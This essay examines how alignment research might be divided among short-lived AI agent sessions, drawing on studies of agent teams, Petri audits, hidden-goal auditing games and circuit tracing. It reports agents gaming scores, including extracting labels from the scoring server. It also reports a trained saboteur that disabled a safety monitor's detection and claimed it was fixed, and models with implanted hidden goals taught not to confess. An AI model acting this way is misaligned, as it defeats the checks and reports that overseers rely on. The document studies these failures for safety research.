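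Software suits this kind of handoff because the work itself contains much of what a successor needs. A new instance can run the program, see which tests fail and continue from there. Research notes can preserve results, data and code just as well, but they are less likely to preserve the reasons behind a decision. For example, an instance might log that a lie detector fails on long conversations and that the next step is to collect more of them, but leave out the three strange transcripts that made it suspect the labels rather than the detector. Its successor would then collect more conversations without checking the labels.

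Better notes would include the strange transcripts, the suspicion and the explanations that the instance had already ruled out, much like the briefs in SearchSwarm. The more of this they include, the better they can replace a continuous context, and the less the arrangement resembles the original proposal. Each instance is still short-lived, and it may have a narrow task and work in parallel with many others. But the notes last as long as the project, and any instance can read them to learn the project's purpose, findings and direction. The arrangement therefore loses one of the proposal's four properties, that each instance has little context. To keep that property, developers would have to give each instance only an extract from the notes, and someone would have to choose the extract before anyone knew which omitted details would matter.

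## What have AI agents doing alignment research shown about dividing it?

In 2026, researchers at Anthropic twice set teams of Claude agents to work on alignment problems for days with little human help. Both problems were outcome-gradable, meaning that the quality of a proposed solution can be measured with a score, so the agents could try many ideas without waiting for a person to judge each one. Every agent in the April study worked on the whole problem for several days. The August study used a fresh session for each new idea, which is much closer to the proposal to use short-lived instances for small tasks.

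### Nine agents on the same problem

People may eventually have to train AI systems that are more capable than they are, and some of their feedback will be wrong. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave their agents a small version of this problem, known as weak-to-strong supervision. A weak model with half a billion parameters labels which of two chat answers people would prefer, and some of its labels are wrong. A stronger model with 4 billion parameters has to learn from these labels. If it only imitates them, it repeats the weak model's mistakes, so the training method has to bring out abilities it already has.

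The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (s − w) / (c − w)

Here w is the weak teacher's score on test questions, s is the student's score after learning from the teacher, and c is the student's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60% and the student could score 80% with correct labels, a method that brings the student to 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans only tuned existing methods and had less time (112 hours between them, if they worked eight hours a day).

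The agents worked for about 89 hours each on average. Each had its own sandbox (an isolated computing environment) where it thought of methods, wrote code, trained models and analysed the results. It could also post findings to a shared forum and download the others' code. Nobody split the problem into subtasks, so each agent had a broad scope, and each could see everything the others had found. The team had only one of the proposal's four properties, parallel work. An agent probably can't fit 89 hours of research into one context, but Wen and colleagues do not report how often the agents started new ones. They also did not compare the team with a single agent working for 800 hours, so it is unclear how much the parallel work helped.

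### Different places to start

Copies of one model are likely to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. Wen and colleagues compared two teams of nine agents. Each agent in one team began with a different, deliberately vague direction, while agents in the other team got none. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), gives two examples of these directions, which were to use interpretability tools and to reweight the training data.

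The undirected agents soon settled on a few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Their team improved more slowly and finished with a lower score, though it still reached almost three times the human result. To measure how far the ideas converged, the researchers had Claude sort them into eleven families of methods and calculated the Shannon entropy of the mix:

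H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of agents working on family i at a given time. Nine agents on nine different families give an entropy of 3.2 bits. Six on one family and three on another give 0.9, and nine on the same family give 0. The undirected team's entropy collapsed quickly, while the directed team's did not.

Each condition had only one team, so some of the difference in scores may be luck. But the directions took almost no effort to write, and they spread out the search without dividing the work. Each agent still did a whole research project and could change its plans as results came in.

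### Plans made in advance

More detailed planning made the agents perform worse in trials that Wen and colleagues ran while developing the system. They call these findings preliminary and did not validate them at full scale.

In one trial, agents that had to follow a fixed sequence did worse than agents with no prescribed workflow. The sequence was to propose ideas, make a plan, write code, run a quick test, train the model fully and analyse the results. When an idea rested on an untested assumption, agents following the sequence moved to a full training run too soon, while the others tended to test the assumption with a small experiment first. An instance whose only task is to write code for someone else's finished plan can't choose to test the assumption first, because the planner has already committed to the experiment.

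The researchers also had Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas in advance. Agents made much less progress with these than with vague directions. The pool leaned towards a few approaches, much as the undirected team had, and extra rounds of sampling and debate only partly corrected this. Many of the ideas sounded sensible but did not work. An agent committed to one of these wasted computation on it after the first bad signs, when it would otherwise have tried something else. Each failure changed what was worth trying next, unlike in a hyperparameter sweep, where a planner can list the runs beforehand.

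A short result can omit the reason for a failure. Suppose a method scores badly because its gradients (the values used to adjust the model during training) grew too large. An agent that reads the training logs can fix the settings and try again. Evolutionary search, a common way to automate research, keeps and modifies ideas according to their scores, so it might abandon the whole approach. An orchestrator could make the same mistake if each instance returned only a score.

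Agents also did better when they could read all of the team's findings. Wen and colleagues tried storing the findings in a database with keyword search, giving agents a more flexible search tool, and copying all the findings into every sandbox. Local copies worked best. Agents mostly typed keyword-like queries even with the flexible tool, but with local files they could browse and find results they would not have known to look for. An instance given only an extract of the findings could not discover the rest this way.

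### High scores that did not carry over

The agents sometimes raised their scores without solving the problem. On a mathematics version of the task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher. On a coding version, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge and used the results. Agents also extracted correct labels from the scoring server by changing their answer to one test question and checking whether the score went up.

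Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. But none of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Capping submissions worked only when the cap was very strict, such as ten in hundreds of hours of work. More instances make the problem worse, because each one might find a flaw in the score and share it through the forum.

Even legitimate methods did not always work on other tasks or models. The best method for the chat task had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. Another top method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse. Wen and colleagues then took one method that had scored 0.78 with the small models and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. This was a limited trial of one idea, and the researchers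 suspect that their way of reading the model's preferences was too simple. They also found that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data used to develop them.

### A fresh session for every idea

The August study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), used much shorter sessions. Its Claude Opus 4.8 agents looked for ways to train ten kinds of misbehaviour out of small open models. The misbehaviours included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals).

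The researchers measured each failure with three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, they calculated what share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score a method closed, then took the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 80%, 40% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 32%, and one that leaves any benchmark unimproved scores zero, so agents could not score well by improving on only one. Agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers hid one further benchmark from them entirely.

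Each run began with four agents surveying the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, or until their scores stopped rising. In each session, an agent went through these steps:

1. It read the survey, the briefing and the team's leaderboard, searched the web and ranked a few possible methods.
2. It wrote a short paper describing its choice before it had any results. A monitoring model checked the code against the rules, for instance that the agent had not copied behaviour from a stronger model.
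3. It trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, a processor suited to training AI models.
4. A separate evaluator scored the trained model, and the agent posted the result and code to a shared forum.

The next session started with a fresh context and a memory file listing that agent's earlier attempts and their scores. An earlier version of the paper, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, shows that nine of the ten runs produced between 151 and 221 methods. Five agents working for 48 hours have 240 hours in total, so each method in those runs took at most 1.1 to 1.6 agent-hours on average.

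Although the sessions were short, each instance had a broad task, which was to choose a method, justify it, build it and test it. It also had plenty of context, including the whole team's results. The work divided well because each session trained the same starting model and ended with a trustworthy score, and because the next session could use the code and the short paper without knowing how the last agent had arrived at them.

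The best methods closed 26% of the gap for sycophancy and 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants), with the other failures in between. The top-scoring method also improved scores on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. Most of the gains held up on models up to 4.7 times larger and in Petri, an open-source tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour.

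The check for side effects was fairly loose. It rejected methods that clearly lowered scores for knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following. But instruction-following scores fell in all ten runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and the methods still passed because the test samples were small.

In a separate early trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the larger Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This result is more encouraging than the April production trial, but the agent was optimising its score on the same Petri audit that produced the final figure.

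People still had to decide what to measure. For each candidate benchmark, the researchers read about 25 examples and 25 model responses to check that it tested the intended behaviour. A poor choice of benchmark could misdirect hundreds of sessions. When one team worked on a single benchmark for prompt injection (instructions hidden in data that a model processes), its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but it closed only 2% on another and made the model worse on a third.

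### What more sessions and shared results added

Extra sessions became less useful as a run went on. Chen and colleagues used Petri, where lower scores are safer, to test methods for reducing deception. The untrained model scored 7.5, a method near the middle of the leaderboard 5.4 and the top method 5.7. For prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Methods near the middle of the leaderboard already gave most of the benefit. However, the researchers tested only four methods for each of the two failures and treat the pattern as an open question.

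Progress also levelled off in two week-long runs with twelve agents. On a 72-billion-parameter model, the agents submitted the winning method 80 hours before the end, and none of the next 112 submissions beat it. Some submissions had higher raw scores, but the researchers rejected them because the models refused too many harmless requests.

Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time to see what the agents needed. This is the closest either Anthropic study came to varying context. The table gives the best score for sycophancy over the first 150 methods.

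| Web access | Literature survey | Shared forum | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 23.3% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 17.1% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 29.4% |
| No | No | Yes | 20.7% |

Compared with agents that had every resource, agents that could not see one another's results closed six points less of the gap, but agents without web access closed six points more, which is hard to explain except by chance. Each condition had only one run, and the researchers say repeated runs of the same condition vary by more than these differences. The table is therefore weak evidence that the forum and the survey help, and it doesn't show by how much.

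### Agents that converge anyway

Sharing results may also draw agents towards the same ideas. Anthropic reports that 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy used one published technique, which trains the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour better answers over worse ones.

In April, different starting directions had kept agents from converging on similar methods. Chen and colleagues tried something similar with human ideas for resisting jailbreaks. They gave seven teams of five agents no human ideas, seven teams one idea to share, and seven teams a different idea for each agent. Teams with five ideas began with more varied methods (1.9 bits of entropy, compared with 1.5 for teams sharing one idea), but that difference disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the runs, all three groups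 were near 0.4 bits, roughly the entropy when ten of the last eleven methods belong to the same family. The teams given no ideas finished with the highest average score, but the differences between groups were within the margin of error.

A larger test also found no benefit from human guidance. Thirty runs that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as 30 that chose their own direction. All the agents had read a literature survey, so even the unguided ones had earlier research to draw on.

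The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because their setups differed. Agents in the April study got vague directions, while those in the August study got detailed proposals and had to implement them faithfully before moving on. The August study also used a newer model and a different problem. Variety in ideas may also matter less when one well-known technique works. In the August study, scores kept rising while ideas became slightly less varied.

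Forcing agents to keep exploring has had mixed results. In two further runs, a judging model rejected any idea it rated as not surprising enough. The best score for sycophancy rose from 23% to 34%, but the top-scoring method did worse in Petri. The best score for power seeking stayed at 41%, but the top-scoring method did much better in Petri. A planner could assign some instances to unusual ideas in case more obvious ideas fail, but these two runs don't show that this usually helps.

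### One attempt for the humans

Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with 28 people who had worked in technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years and had each published on at least one of the failures. These people submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures, with up to eight hours for each, and the research team implemented them. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after the team of agents had searched for an average of 6.4 hours.

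The researchers do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents could see a score of zero, change the method and try again more than a hundred times. A method could score zero for failing to improve just one benchmark, even if it was promising and needed only one adjustment. Only four of the seven failures had a human idea that passed the capability checks and scored above zero.

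Taking the best of many attempts also exaggerates the agents' success. If 150 equally good methods had scores with random errors whose standard deviation was three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high. The size of the agents' lead also depends on which human result is used. For deception, Anthropic's headline comparison is 85% for the agents and 20% for the humans, but the 20% is the average of six human proposals. The agents' best method was only about 20% better than the best human one.

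A fairer test would let human researchers run experiments for as long as the agents did. The existing test mostly shows the advantage of getting feedback. Short-lived instances keep this advantage if each one can read the previous one's results.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have directly varied session length or context while keeping the research problem and total computation the same. Every agent in the August study used fresh sessions, so the study cannot show whether one continuous context would have done better or worse.

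The code is public, and such a test would not be very expensive. At the reported $4 per agent-hour for model use, a run with five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, plus GPUs. Some teams could keep the existing design, others could let each agent continue in one context for as long as possible, and others could give each instance only the briefing and one assigned idea. Seven runs of each design would cost about $20,000 in model use if the hourly rate stayed the same. The third design would also test the part of the proposal that both studies left out.

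### Two questions without a score

Much alignment research has no score for agents to improve. Bowkis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment research includes important fuzzy tasks, which take judgement both to do and to check. Many of these tasks are hard to supervise, so automated research could look convincing while containing systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice.

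In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, whose results the agents could not find online. One paper was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about detecting when new data differs from what a model for tabular data was built to handle, which is AI research but not specifically alignment. The researchers who wrote the papers had spent months on the same questions, and they reviewed the agents' answers as if for a leading conference.

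Each project had one main Claude Opus 4.8 agent, which could use subagents and keep a research log. The agent had six days, including a one-day extension, and $3,000 for model use. The agents did all the engineering, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired broken computing environments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing.

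Both papers were clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The authors liked the literature reviews and a few minor findings, and found some of the initial hypotheses similar to their own. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. The agent on the personas project planned to spend 36 to 48 hours trying three methods. After a quick test of one gave some positive results, it ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. They also ignored instructions on paper length and on how long to explore, and left more than half of their model budget unspent.

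This result is difficult to compare with the August study because both session length and scoring differed. The same model succeeded in short sessions on problems with a score and failed in long projects on questions without one. The missing score seems the more likely explanation, since an agent with a score finds out within an hour or two that a method doesn't work. But a long context may also have contributed to the forgotten instructions and the reluctance to start over.

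One part of the work, reviewing, went to a subagent that saw only the finished paper and a review form. It found many of the problems that the human experts later raised. In the data project, for example, the agent had tried six hand-designed measures of signals from inside the model and concluded that no such signal would help. The subagent pointed out that these six failures did not establish that conclusion, and the human reviewer later called it a huge leap.

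The main agent responded to the criticism by narrowing its claims and adding caveats instead of designing a better experiment. The reviews also mixed serious problems with minor ones, so the agent gave both kinds similar weight. Because both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the reviewing subagent recognised quality or would have rejected any paper.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approaches. Another run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, reproduced nearly all the same failures, so the problem was not limited to one model or its tools.

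Nobody tested whether a fresh instance would have handled the reviews better. It could read the research question, the criticism and the experiment logs, then decide whether to repair the paper or start again. It would be less inclined to keep the existing plan, but it would still need the judgement to recognize which criticism revision couldn't fix and to design a better experiment.

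## Which examinations of a model split into short sessions, and which do not?

Much alignment research examines a finished model to find out whether it lies, whether it has a hidden goal, or how it arrives at an answer. Thousands of instances can test a model's behaviour at the same time, because each test is a separate conversation. But explaining how a model's internals produce a single answer usually takes a series of experiments, and researchers choose each one based on the results of the last.

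### Hundreds of separate conversations

The August study confirmed its results with Petri (Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions). Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes how it works. A researcher starts with a hypothesis, such as that a model will resist a change to its instructions, and writes a "seed instruction", a short description of a scenario that could test it. In one seed, a wealth manager asks the model for portfolio advice. The model can read in a file that from tomorrow it must favour high-risk investments for all clients, because these bring in more fees.

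An AI agent called the auditor acts out the scenario. It writes the target model's instructions, plays the user, and makes up tools and the results they return. If the target refuses a request, the auditor can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. Afterwards another model, the judge, picks out the important passages, writes a summary based on them, and scores the conversation from 1 to 10 on 36 measures, such as deception of the user. The researcher then reads the conversations with the most worrying scores.

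Each seed goes to a separate auditor, which doesn't need to know about the other seeds. In a pilot, Anthropic ran 111 seeds with each of five auditor models, which produced 555 conversations per target. The same five models judged every conversation, which produced 2,775 sets of scores per target. Across 14 targets, that made 7,770 conversations and 38,850 sets of scores, and no conversation had to wait for another.

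Petri can also run very precise experiments. Anthropic used it to test how much models rely on their written reasoning. The auditor asked the target a true-or-false question, rewrote the target's reasoning to support the opposite answer, and checked whether the target changed its answer. Each of the 8,000 questions had its own seed. Models ignored the altered reasoning more often when the question was easy. Building this test took about 15 minutes with Petri, whereas building it from scratch had taken more than an afternoon.

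The individual scores are noisy. When a judge scored the same conversations twice, the two sets of scores typically correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Gemini 2.5 Pro, as auditor, mistook itself for the target in about 10% of conversations, but each such error spoils only the conversation it occurs in.

Running more conversations does not correct a flaw they all share. GPT-5 seemed to judge OpenAI's models more leniently than other judges did. Auditors also sounded artificial when they played users. They used the word "curious" 233 times as often as people in a large collection of real chats, so a target might recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

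People also had to supply the ideas. Anthropic found that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios, though good at writing variations on a scenario that a person had described. In its study of whistleblowing, researchers read conversations in which Claude Sonnet 3.7, acting as an agent inside fictional companies, reported apparent wrongdoing to outsiders. They noticed four factors that might explain this and tested them in a new batch of conversations with several models. In one variation, the company was dumping clean water into the ocean, which was described in its documents as harmless. Models still sometimes tried to report it, though less often. The conversations within each batch ran in parallel, but somebody had to read the first batch as a whole before anyone could design the second.

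Petri has a new steward, which The Rundown AI's *Petri at a glance* lists as Meridian Labs. The basic division of work into seeds, auditors and judges is the same.

### Twenty bad conversations in two thousand

Conversations that are easy to run separately can still be hard to summarise. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic. In one test, a saboteur had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. The saboteur made the monitor's detection functions return nothing and reported that the problem was fixed. The researchers prepared two more versions without this training and asked a colleague to work out which of the five were saboteurs.

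Anthropic's internal version of Petri produced about 2,100 conversations from about 700 seeds. The scores and summaries of individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage correctly. But the automated report and average scores for each model exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The human auditor read some of the highest-scoring conversations and identified all five models correctly within the two-hour limit.

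The other two saboteurs didn't stand out in the average scores because all five models sometimes misbehaved erratically. If 20 of 2,100 conversations score 10 for sabotage and the rest average 2, the overall average is 2.08, which looks harmless. Treutlein and colleagues say the automated auditor would have succeeded alone if the saboteurs had been compared with the released Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaves much less. They had not trained the saboteurs to hide, so the test provides little evidence about models that do.

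Splitting the examination into short sessions worked well in this case. The individual results contained the evidence, but the report lost it by averaging the conversations instead of listing the worst ones.

### Thirty million small jobs

Labelling the internal parts of a model divides into even smaller tasks. A language model contains many units called neurons, each of which produces a number, its activation, for every token the model processes. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. Researchers therefore train a second network to describe the model's activity in terms of "features", which more often correspond to one recognisable concept, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's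 lightweight model.

An AI instance can label a feature by reading a handful of passages in which the feature is active and writing down what they have in common. It doesn't need to know anything about the other features. Another instance can then test the label by using it to predict where the feature will be active in new text, with no other information about the feature. The label's score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations. If each label took ten seconds, a thousand instances working at once could label 30 million features in about three and a half days.

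Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this method in 2023, when they used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older model. Most of the labels scored poorly. Only a little over 1,000 neurons had a label that scored 0.8 or more, where 1 is perfect. Newer tools can work without a fixed list of labels. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues took activations from 50 standard prompts and asked an oracle about each token five times. Each query is also a separate job, though the answers were sometimes too vague or noisy to be useful.

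A label can be accurate and still leave out what a researcher most needs to know. Marks and colleagues trained a model with the hidden goal of pleasing reward models (programs that score a model's answers during training). Its training documents described fictional research on these programs' quirks, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and the model learned to exploit the quirks. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature in this model that, in ordinary documents, was active almost only in passages about the research. Anyone labelling the feature from those passages would have called it something like "biases of reward models".

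That label would have been right, but the feature was also active in all 100 short conversations the researchers tried, whatever their subject. When they presented the same 100 questions as plain text, without the format of a conversation, it was active in only one. The goal had become part of how the model behaved as an assistant, and an instance that saw only excerpts from documents could not have found this out. Lindsey and colleagues call their own brief labels very rough. Researchers can use such labels to decide where to look, but they still need to investigate what a feature does in a particular case.

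### Many investigators, one hidden goal

Marks and colleagues built this model for an auditing game in which investigators try to discover the model's hidden goal. Three of four human teams succeeded. In July 2025, Anthropic gave the same game to an AI investigator that could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools.

A single investigator found the goal 13% of the time under realistic conditions. It often got stuck on an early hypothesis. Anthropic then ran many investigators in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

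Independent attempts should help more than this. If one investigator succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent investigators succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.13, the chance that at least one of several independent investigators finds the hidden goal is 43% for four investigators, 75% for ten and 94% for twenty. A large pool that reaches only 42% must lose some of the potential benefit. Copies of one model may have settled on the same wrong hypotheses, or the combining agent may have failed to recognise that some of them had found the goal. The 42% may also be somewhat inflated, because Anthropic developed the investigator on the same game it used for the test.

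Pooling helps when an agent gets stuck on its first idea, because a fresh instance can start with a different one. The investigators also had trouble keeping track of their work during long investigations, which is another reason to run several shorter ones. But each investigator took on the whole problem with every tool available. As with the nine agents in the April study, the benefit came from making more attempts, not from narrowing the tasks.

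Anthropic tested two other agents at the same time. One built behavioural tests on request, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished a model with an implanted behaviour from one without it. Most failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours, so repeating the runs would probably not have helped much. The other held hundreds of conversations in parallel, as Petri does, and uncovered seven of ten implanted behaviours. A person still had to review the many suspicious conversations it produced.

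One game with one hidden goal is a narrow test. Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger one with 56 models. They implanted each of 14 behaviours in four models trained in different ways, and taught the models not to confess. One behaviour was subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally.

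The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. In each investigation it could write up to 25,000 tokens, then named up to ten possible hidden behaviours. It succeeded if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 investigations of each model with each of 13 sets of tools, 11,648 in all. The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time when its only tool was ordinary conversation.

How much pooling attempts could help depends on how the successes are distributed. If each attempt had a 35.5% chance of exposing any given model, five independent attempts would expose 89% of the models. But if investigators always succeeded on the same 35.5% of models and always failed on the rest, five attempts would expose no more models than one attempt. The real results were somewhere in between. Using only conversation, investigators found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64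 attempts, but on one model they found opposition to AI regulation in only one of 16.

A pool would also have to deal with the wrong guesses. Sixteen investigators can name up to 160 behaviours, and in a real audit nobody knows in advance which is right.

### Giving the broad search to a tool

The same experiment shows that part of an investigation can be split off. Sheshadri and colleagues gave the investigator three special ways of questioning a model:

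- In text completion, the model continues a piece of raw text instead of replying to a user.
- In prefilling, the investigator fixes the first words of the model's answer.
- In user sampling, the model has to write the user's next message.

None of these helped when the investigator had to think of the prompts itself. Success rates stayed at 34.5% to 35.0%, about the same as with conversation alone. In two thirds of the runs where text completion was available, the investigator never used it.

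Sheshadri and colleagues then had an auxiliary model write a varied set of prompts for each technique. A program ran all of them and gave the investigator the prompts and answers. This raised the success rate to 58.0% for text completion, 53.2% for user sampling and 51.6% for prefilling. The techniques were the same, but a tool now did the broad search that the investigator tended to skip. It could run the prompts separately because none of them depended on the answer to another.

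For example, the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers behaved normally unless the user mentioned working for Anthropic, so an investigator in ordinary conversation rarely saw anything odd. When the tool made the model write users' messages, some of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated researchers from different companies. It found the flattery in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

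The tools helped much less with the hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had then been penalised for confessing it. No tool raised the success rate on these models by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 lowered it. A broad search helps only if some of its prompts bring out the behaviour.

### How a model finds a rhyme

An auditor can succeed without explaining how the hidden behaviour works inside the model. Circuit tracing, which Lindsey and colleagues used on Claude 3.5 Haiku, is meant to provide that kind of explanation, and it has more interdependent steps than an audit does.

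The researchers first build a "replacement model", which uses features in place of some of the original model's parts. For a particular prompt and output word, a program calculates which features contributed to that word, which features contributed to those, and so on back to the prompt. It then removes the weak connections, leaving an attribution graph. Researchers label the features in the graph and group those with related meanings. Because the replacement model copies the original imperfectly, the graph is only a hypothesis about how the original works. To test it, the researchers turn features up or down in the original model and see whether the output changes as predicted.

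In one investigation, Lindsey and colleagues studied how the model writes rhyming couplets. Given a line ending with "grab it", it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The last word has to rhyme and make sense, yet the model writes one token at a time. They expected the model to improvise, writing most of the line without having selected a rhyme. At the end of the line, features for sound and meaning would together favour "rabbit".

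The graph instead showed that important features were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the rhyme activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", and the "rabbit" features later promoted that word at the end of the line. The researchers therefore dropped their original hypothesis and proposed that the model picks out possible endings before it starts the line.

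They tested this by suppressing the features for "rabbit" and inserting a feature for "green" that they had found in another poem. This changed the likely last word when they did it at the line break, but had no effect at any other position.

That result led the researchers to ask whether the planned ending also shapes the words before it. A new graph, for the word "like", showed the "rabbit" features supporting a comparison. When the researchers changed the planned word and had the model rewrite the whole line, the sentence structure changed to fit the new ending. Finally, they inserted "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended with the inserted word in 70% of cases.

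The table breaks the investigation into steps. The times are Lindsey and colleagues' general figures for how long successful traces take people with a trained eye. The researchers did not separately time their work on this poem. The other entries are inferences from their account.

| Step | What the worker needs to know | Time | Can someone check it alone? | Does it change the next step? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
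| Choose a behaviour and a first hypothesis | What is already known about how models write | Varies | No | Yes, it decides which word to trace |
| Compute the graph for "rabbit" | The prompt, the word and the software | Computer time | Yes, by running it again | Only once someone reads it |
| Label and group the features | Passages for each feature, and the poem | Part of the 1–2 hours for the overall picture | Partly | Yes, it affects which paths stand out |
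| Notice the planning at the line break | The whole graph and the original hypothesis | Under 10 minutes for the key mechanism | No, it needs an experiment | Yes, it replaces the hypothesis |
| Suppress or insert planned words | Which features to change, where, and the expected result | Extra time for validation | Yes | Yes, especially if the prediction fails |
| Trace "like" and rewrite the line | That planning happens at the line break | Another trace, plus validation | Partly | Yes, it extends the explanation |
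| Repeat on 25 poems | Two features and a rule for counting successes | Extra time, but the poems can run in parallel | Yes | Little |

A fresh instance could compute the graph, carry out a specified intervention or repeat it on 25 poems, and each of these jobs fits in a short brief. Noticing what happens at the line break is much harder to assign. An instance asked to describe how sound and meaning combine at the last word might have done that without mentioning the line break, and nobody could have written a brief that directed it there without already suspecting the answer.

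### An intervention that failed

The poem surprised the researchers once, and their experiments then supported the revised hypothesis. In another investigation, they asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, and it apologised for not finding anyone of that name. When they asked about Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball". Their graphs suggested that features for being unable to answer are active by default in every conversation, and that features for familiar names suppress them. One of the experiments in this investigation went wrong.

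When Lindsey and colleagues turned up the features for a known answer in the question about Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. Their hypothesis predicted this. But when they turned up the features for unfamiliar names in the question about Jordan, Haiku did not refuse to answer. Many of the interventions also had to be far stronger than the features' normal activity to have an interesting effect. They concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

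An instance assigned only the Batkin experiment would have correctly reported a success, and one assigned only the Jordan experiment would have correctly reported a failure. Someone had to compare both results with the whole proposed circuit to see that the mechanism was partly right but incomplete.

The incomplete explanation was still useful. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. Based on the circuit, the researchers suspected that Haiku recognised his name without knowing any of his papers. They found that the features for known answers were weakly active, and when they suppressed these features strongly enough, Haiku refused to name a paper. They could hardly have thought of this test before studying Batkin and Jordan.

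### Choosing among prompts

These are the successful cases. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If an unsuccessful prompt takes as long as a successful one, each success requires four to eight hours of tracing, plus time for validation.

Different instances can examine different prompts. If each prompt has an independent one-in-four chance of yielding an insight, eight instances with one prompt each have a 90% chance of finding at least one. This is a good way to look for interesting mechanisms when it does not matter which prompts reveal them. It helps less if a developer needs to know why a model lied in one particular conversation, because that conversation may be among the three quarters of cases where the method gives no insight, and insights into other prompts would do little to explain it.

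Even a successful explanation may cover only some cases of a behaviour. The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they studied. Haiku may not always plan its rhymes, or the replacement model may have missed some features. Tracing more poems with the same tool would not show which explanation is correct.

### Where missing context hurt the agents

When AI agents in the auditing experiments worked with evidence from inside a model, missing context mattered little if they only had to check a stated hypothesis. In one of Anthropic's examples, the investigator's interpretability tools suggested that a model recommended bottled water too often, and the investigator confirmed this by questioning the model. A fresh instance could have done this check from a one-sentence brief.

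Agents had more trouble forming the hypothesis, even when they had the right evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results directly into the code. Features for the input and output formats of programming contests were active inside these models. The agent saw this and asked general questions about puzzles and coding, but did not test for the cheating. A longer record of the investigation would not obviously have helped, because the agent already had the clue but failed to connect it to a kind of cheating it could have tested for.

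In other cases the clue was enough. Conversation alone had revealed the model's opposition to AI regulation in one of 16 attempts. A list of active features raised this to eight, and an activation oracle raised it to 14.

Agents also lost track of information they had gathered. The investigator that Sheshadri and colleagues built kept a research log and a list of behaviours it suspected. These could also serve as handoff notes.

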